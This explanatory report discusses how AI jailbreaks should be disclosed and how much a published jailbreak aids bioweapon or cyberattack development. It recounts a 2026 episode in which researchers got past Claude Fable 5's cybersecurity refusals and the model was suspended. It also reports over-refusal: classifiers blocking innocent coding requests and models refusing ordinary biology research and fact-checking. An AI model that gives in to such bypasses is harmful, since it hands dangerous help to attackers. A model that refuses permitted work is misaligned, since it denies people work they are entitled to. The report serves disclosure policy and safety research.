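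Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both by requiring only six fields and choosing the optional ones based on earlier answers.

The form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form blocks the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the system produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the affected product, and the researcher decides which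 of them, if any, should receive it.

By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone trying to steal a collection of unfixed flaws. Each recipient still has to protect its own copy. FLARE-AI has been public since July 2026 and can send reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Security researchers tested early versions by entering real flaws they had found, and the team improved the form based on their comments. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it does not require companies to respond.

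### A center to coordinate disclosure

FLARE-AI leaves the choice of recipients to the researcher, who may not know which companies have built products on a faulty model. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. These could include training data suppliers, model developers, websites that host models, app developers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

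Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar organization to do more. It would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund that the developers finance. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Developers currently grade the jailbreaks reported to them and have an incentive to understate the severity.

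Such a center would hold dangerous information and need the trust of competing companies. If developers paid for it, its staff might hesitate to embarrass them. It would also need a way to respond when a developer ignores a report. A software coordinator can publish the flaw, but publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do more harm than the developer's delay.

The center could instead follow Project Zero's 2025 trial and name the developer, the report date and the flaw's severity, without describing the technique. That would put some pressure on the developer, but attackers would also learn which model to try.

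## Could a disclosed flaw help someone build a biological weapon?

A published jailbreak is still a long way from a biological attack. After a researcher publishes it, several more things have to happen:

1. A person who wants to do harm learns of the jailbreak.
2. It still works when that person tries it.
3. The model gives correct answers that the person can use.
4. The person could not have got the same help elsewhere.
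5. The person can obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

Let $q_k$ be the chance that a would-be attacker gets through step $k$ after getting through all the earlier ones. The chance that publication gives this attacker a weapon they would not otherwise have had is

$$q_1 \, q_2 \, q_3 \, q_4 \, q_5.$$

If each chance were 20%, the result would be about one in 3,000. Nobody knows the real values, and multiplying averages can understate the risk because the same people tend to do well at several steps. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten is a trained biologist with a 50% chance of getting useful answers and a 20% chance of completing the laboratory work, while everyone else has chances of 10% and 1%. The averages across all attackers are 14% and 2.9%, and multiplying them gives 0.4%. But 1.1% of attackers would actually manage both steps, and over nine-tenths of them would be biologists.

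Most of the evidence on these steps concerns novices. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong group to study because AI will become dangerously helpful to experts first.

### Who would use a published jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that five of the cases could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous to study them. Anthropic says it is hard to tell what such people intend. It does not think the cases mean that attacks using Claude are imminent, but it links significant research efforts to "state actors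 of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

A state program can probably find its own jailbreaks, so a published one would at most save it some time. An isolated novice might never find one and would gain far more from publication, but is the least likely to succeed in a laboratory. The most worrying reader is someone in between, such as a trained biologist who doesn't know how to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

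From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated the answers of Anthropic's models did not need a jailbreak to get past its classifiers against biological weapons, because the classifiers did not run on the platforms they used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with access at roughly 50,000. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

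Disguising a request may also be enough to get past a model's safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 46 fictional research tasks that each concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62%. Many combinations refused ordinary research at least as often as they refused the concealed hazards. The test shows that keeping jailbreaks secret blocks only one of several ways to get past those safeguards, though an answer to a disguised request isn't necessarily useful to an attacker.

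### Would it still work?

A developer that runs its own model can retrain it or adjust a classifier at any time, so a published prompt may stop working within days, but it may also keep working much longer. The New York Times, for example, found that a standard jailbreak still worked on ChatGPT.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tracks how models respond to 542 expert-written biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' scores barely changed between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November. A model's safeguards can therefore change after release, so an attacker can't assume that a model will respond as it did a month earlier. The prompts didn't include jailbreaks, so the results don't show how long a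 jailbreak keeps working.

### Are the answers correct and useful?

AI models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Novices can use some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Even after a jailbreak removes a model's refusals, the user still has to know what to ask and which answers to believe.

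Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, presents a review of hundreds of papers on what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far the results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefense for about 15 years, and the preprint is partly a guide to the work that remains before anyone can connect the two. (Turner tried to have AI agents check its facts, but nearly every model refused because of the subject.)

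Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests that eight AI companies used and found two problems. Models quickly reach the top scores on public benchmarks, which then can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Even benchmarks designed to measure practical laboratory skills leave out much of real laboratory work. A high score is therefore evidence about the third step in the chain but gives very little evidence about the fifth.

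### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects.

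An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The main question, which the team had registered in advance, was how many would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

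| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, AI did not significantly improve completion of the core tasks. It significantly helped with growing cells only for people who attended nearly every session. That was one of many comparisons, so luck could explain it.

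The AI group also had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, there was a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62. Because so few people had finished, they chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

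The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the lower completion rates actually observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. For the core tasks, the confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI hindering novices and with AI more than doubling their chance of success.

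The AI group did not use the models especially well. Four in ten never uploaded an image to the AI, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the AI group was in roughly the position of someone whose jailbreak had defeated those classifiers. The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, did not have to hide, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. It was harder in that they couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and the sessions added up to only about four weeks of full-time work. If 6%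 of novices can complete the core tasks in that time, a determined person with a year might do considerably better, with or without AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The advance registration also makes it harder to shape the results afterward.

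The models are also out of date. The trial began with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

### How much protection does inexperience give?

Many people concluded from the trial that AI can't replace *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that scientists gain through experience and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and others from SecureBio and RAND, 2026) complicates this conclusion with a reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

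They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer and then assemble them by hand. According to the original count, 56 participants in the AI group requested the right pieces, but only 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggests that most failed because they lacked manual skill. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work could be as high as 41%.

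Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely, though nobody has yet published such a trial. Most of the 29 people with a workable plan still did not finish, so better advice would remove only part of the difficulty.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), from SecureBio, argues more broadly that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. It draws on its authors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Following a protocol reliably and recognizing common failures take weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of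 experience.

Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that many people already have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international engineering biology competition each year. If they are right, inexperience offers little protection, because a motivated person can overcome it in a few months. Their argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, which would be hard to prove publicly without describing that route.

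*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, makes the best case for the opposite view. It argues from the history of weapons programs that written instructions have never been enough. The Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce it until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took years of further testing.

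On this account, some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any of its members, and disappears when the team breaks up. A novice also can't tell whether an AI's instructions contain a critical error. Producing a dangerous organism is only an early stage. Each later stage, including processing, stabilizing and spreading it, requires different skills and can ruin the work of the previous stage. Olvera likewise argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and can't learn them by reading.

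The trial supports each side on a different point. To the organizers' surprise, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, so at least one supposedly tacit skill is easier to acquire than many people thought. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with every material supplied, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at a sequence of them.

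The two sides are also thinking about different weapons. The Soviet program was meant to produce weapons reliably on a military scale. Someone trying to start an outbreak with a contagious organism would not need a factory, so some of the Soviet difficulties would not apply. But an inexperienced attacker would still have to produce the organism, contagious or not, without being able to tell good advice from bad. Inexperience probably stops most people for now, but it is a poor reason to make expert help freely available to everyone, because trained biologists can judge the advice and better models will make fewer errors that a novice has to catch.

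### Obtaining materials

The trial excluded the problem of getting materials, so its success rates don't reflect how hard that is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this an important barrier. Export controls force secret programs to buy from scattered suppliers, and equipment bought this way may not work together, which causes delays and takes more expertise to fix.

AI could weaken some of these controls. Companies that make DNA to order use software to recognize dangerous sequences, and Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at several universities have warned that AI could design sequences to evade that software. The warning applies to specialized biological models as well as chatbots, so fixing a chatbot jailbreak would not necessarily remove the risk.

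### Where developers place their models

Developers set thresholds for biological risk and add safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic has two, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic explained for Claude Mythos 5.1 that a model reaches CB-1 if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

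Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* also classifies Claude Sonnet 5.5, a less powerful model, as CB-1. So Anthropic now assumes that a widely available product could help with a known weapon if its safeguards failed.

OpenAI took a similar step earlier, in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* put that system in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. Active Site's trial, which was under way at the time, later found no significant benefit from other models of about the same age. That result doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision, because these thresholds are partly a precaution. A company that waits for a trial to prove uplift may not learn the answer until a year after it releases the model.

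CB-2 is harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this decision was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two research problems with the model's help. Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have done the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 who worked on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report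 has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The commentator Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have counted as crossing it, and he doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the previous version, found that Anthropic's judgment relies mostly on exercises in which people try to get expert-level work from the model. That judgment could become wrong if a future team finds a better way to use the same model.

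These thresholds affect how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A universal jailbreak of Fable's biology safeguards could therefore give any customer much of the help that Anthropic reserves for organizations it has checked.

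It is hard to turn any of this into a probability of attack. In a survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of Active Site's trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such forecasts can be wrong, though. Before they learned the original trial's results, the forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates.

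### What open-weight models do to the case for secrecy

A jailbreak helps an attacker only to the extent that the jailbroken model provides more than they could get without it. If an open-weight model that no longer refuses gives equally good answers, the jailbreak adds almost nothing, and keeping it secret protects almost nobody. Open-weight models have given lawmakers instructions for violence in one test and attempted cyberattacks for government testers in another. Neither test measured whether the models' biology answers were as good as those of the best commercial chatbots, so neither shows how much a jailbreak of those chatbots would add.

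A careful attacker might even prefer the open-weight model. Anthropic disrupted its five biological cases because it could observe how people used Claude. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer has no record of how they use it. However, the largest models need expensive hardware, and a company that rents it out may do its own monitoring.

The argument weakens when the commercial model is well ahead of open-weight models. Suppose open-weight models take six months to match a new commercial model's ability in biology. A jailbreak published on the day of release would give attackers that ability six months early, while one published five months later would give it to them one month early. By this reasoning, keeping a jailbreak secret is most valuable soon after a model's release and becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up. Secrecy also matters more for a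 model like Mythos 5, which its developer considers dangerous without safeguards, than for an older chatbot that gives textbook information.

Dangerous help is still dangerous when it is already available from open-weight models. A chatbot's refusal can't stop an attacker who can get the same help from one of these models, so controls on materials and the difficulty of laboratory work have to stop the attacker at the last step.

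### The flaw, the prompt and the answer

People who argue about publishing a flaw often mean different things by it. A researcher can publish the fact that the flaw exists, the prompt that exploits it or the answer that the model gave. These affect the chain in different ways:

| Step | Publishing that the flaw exists | Publishing the prompt | Publishing the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of it | Attackers learn which model to try | Attackers get a working technique | Attackers get the content itself |
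| Still working | They must find the technique themselves | It works until the developer fixes it | A fix makes no difference |
| Correct, useful answers | No direct help | They can ask their own questions | They get only what the answer contains |
| Not available elsewhere | No change | Adds what open-weight models can't provide | Makes the content available to everyone |
| Materials and laboratory work | No direct help | The model may help solve problems along the way | Helps only if the answer covers the problem |

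Publishing only that a flaw exists helps attackers least. They learn that a search may succeed, which could encourage some of them to try, but they still have to find the jailbreak themselves. The statement "Model X failed a biological-weapons test in March" contains nothing that would help anyone in a laboratory.

Publishing the prompt helps an attacker more because it skips that search. A universal jailbreak also lets the attacker keep asking questions when the work goes wrong, and novices without a mentor otherwise lack this troubleshooting help. Unless the model is open-weight, the developer can at least partly reverse the damage by blocking the technique on its own servers.

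The answer is different because no software update can withdraw it. A harmless or mistaken answer does little damage, but a correct one remains correct after the developer has fixed the model. Expert commentary can make publishing an answer more dangerous, because much of the difficulty for a novice is telling good advice from bad, and a specialist who explains which parts are right removes that difficulty. The scientists who showed their transcripts to the New York Times were therefore right to ask it to withhold details, even though the outline of their findings was already public.

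In biology, researchers usually don't need to publish a model's answer to show that a safeguard failed. They can report how many independent experts reviewed the answer, whether it contained errors, and whether the same information was available through a search engine. Readers then have to trust the experts to some extent.

### Explosives and cyberattacks

Building a bomb takes fewer steps than building a biological weapon. GAO's investigators obtained viable plans for a bombing without any special training, and an attacker would not need to keep an organism alive or prevent contamination. The main practical barriers are buying materials without alerting the authorities and avoiding the police. Publishing a model's answer could therefore be dangerous even if the information is fairly ordinary, although a bomb's damage, unlike an outbreak's, is limited to one place.

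Attackers can carry out a cyberattack without any physical work. When Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI's systems, they learned immediately whether each attempt had worked. An AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, so a jailbreak that unlocks a model's hacking ability leaves the attacker with much less to do than one that unlocks its knowledge of biology. Anthropic is temporarily blocking a wider range of innocent cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5, although it found no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack. Defenders can often patch the software under attack within days, an advantage they lack in biology.

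## What happened when an outside finding took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded by restricting the model three days after its release, and Anthropic switched it off for all customers for nearly three weeks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. The people involved still disagree about whether the researchers had found anything dangerous.

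### Testing before release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the public version and had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. When its classifiers detected a request in a sensitive area such as cybersecurity, they passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

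In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

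Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

### Pliny's first claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Pliny the Liberator, known for jailbreaking AI models, almost immediately claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the evidence, which included screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and what Pliny said were the model's hidden instructions.

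Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that this did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The security expert Schneier (2026) disagreed, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

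They may have meant different things. Getting a model to answer after it has refused defeats one safeguard, even if the others still work. Anthropic could check its records for the answers Fable 5 had given, but readers of Pliny's post had only the screenshots.

### How Amazon's finding reached the government

The government acted on a different report, from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also tested Fable 5 that week. Amazon's researchers gave the model software that contained vulnerabilities, some publicly known and some planted for the test, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Its author, Luta founder Katie Moussouris, helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, and Anthropic had privately shown her the report.

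Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers got around the refusal and, after several manual steps, turned the model's output into scripts for testing repairs to the software. Anthropic later said that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Reports differ on why Amazon ran the tests and whom it told first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

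Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Fortune (2026) reported on June 15 that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

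Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The two had fought over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with access to Mythos had, according to the White House, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

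*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it. Amazon's finding set off the government's response, but officials might have handled the same finding about a company they trusted with a few phone calls and a software update.

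### The order of June 12

On Friday, June 12, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Amodei then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but he did not persuade them. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

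At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get the government's approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about exports of computer chips to China, but never one this broad. Charlie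 Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses online.

### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic's main argument was that this particular jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers almost nothing they couldn't have got from other models. It repeated their work with Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability.

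Administration officials disagreed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak for the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted one. According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration imposed the controls "reluctantly". Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

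Anthropic had encouraged this view of its product by saying in its launch announcement that models of this class "present significant risks". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from people who defend computer systems,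 while attackers could use other models to do the same things. Stamos told Axios that defenders also need demonstrations of how a vulnerability works, and that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, so their signatures are weak evidence about the finding itself, though good evidence that defenders wanted the model back. She had read the report and thought it showed ordinary defensive work. Her view warrants some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report, though she also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

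The comparison showed that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, but people might have used the same bypass on harder targets, where Fable 5 could do things that other public models could not. Neither officials nor Anthropic could rule that out in one afternoon. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. The finding was therefore probably minor, although the public has only Anthropic's account of the review.

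This uncertainty could have justified a short pause on June 12 even if the finding turned out to be harmless. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz argues that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down when the government asked. It is harder to defend an order that gave Anthropic no specific concern to answer.

### The fix and its price

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and on June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*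 (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's main change was a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Someone who tries often enough will probably still get an answer. Anthropic says such an answer may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier stops new ones.

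The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for these extra refusals, so it is impossible to judge whether the change was worthwhile. It would be easy to justify if it interrupted one more programmer in 10,000, but hard to justify if it interrupted one in 50, because Haiku 4.5 could do what the classifier was meant to block.

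When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. So for this kind of task, the fix denies an attacker very little, while programmers whose innocent requests are blocked get answers from a weaker model.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense. The fix worked against the specific technique, at least by Anthropic's figures, but it did make the model worse for defense. In a later essay, she criticized "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

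### Was it a miss or an accepted risk?

Anthropic calls the behavior a borderline case within the classifiers' safety margin. It had also said before the order that it expected narrow jailbreaks, and in that sense had accepted the general risk.

Anthropic probably missed this technique, however. Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request, then did much the same work when they took a different approach. If Anthropic had decided to allow the work, it would have had no reason to block the first request. It has not said that its staff or the outside testers found the technique before release, despite their thousands of hours of testing.

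The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to dismiss as borderline than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's published description of Fable 5's safeguards lists developing an exploit among the "high-risk dual use" activities that it expects the model to block. It is debatable whether a simple demonstration counts as developing an exploit, but if it does, the model failed to block something Anthropic expected it to block, even though the code gave no uplift. The argument in June would have been clearer if each side had said whether it was talking about a safeguard failing or about the model making someone more dangerous.

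Anthropic later decided to permit much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. According to its documentation, Claude Fable 5.1, a later version, allows people to look for vulnerabilities in source code but should still block the other risky uses that Fable 5 blocked. If Anthropic had set this policy in June, most of the researchers' report would have described a model working as intended.

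### When the government hears early

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, Anthropic would have had weeks or months to investigate Amazon's finding before anyone else could act on it. Instead, it had three days at most, because the model had been public for only that long. Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, the warning was of little use once Jassy had spoken to Bessent.

Telling the government early has advantages. Officials can test the flaw themselves, as they did here, and find out whether other companies' models share it. They can also press a developer that underestimates a report. The source who described the government's thinking to Axios accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

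But unlike a disclosure coordinator, a government can also remove a product from the market, and in June the government had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify that. The open letter's signatories asked for rules made in public and for "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026). Without such rules, a company could damage a competitor by taking a minor finding straight to officials. Nothing suggests that Amazon meant to do this, and it stood to lose money if Anthropic did.

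Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and let it test new safeguards independently. The episode also led Anthropic to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are helping to develop.

### Do bans discourage reporting?

If reporting a minor flaw can take a product away from millions of people, some researchers will hesitate to report one. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others complained that they never got to use Fable 5. Nolan also reports a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

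The threat of a ban also gives developers a strong reason to take reports seriously. After the episode, Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers could therefore report a flaw more easily in July than in June, but they had also seen how much disruption a report could cause.

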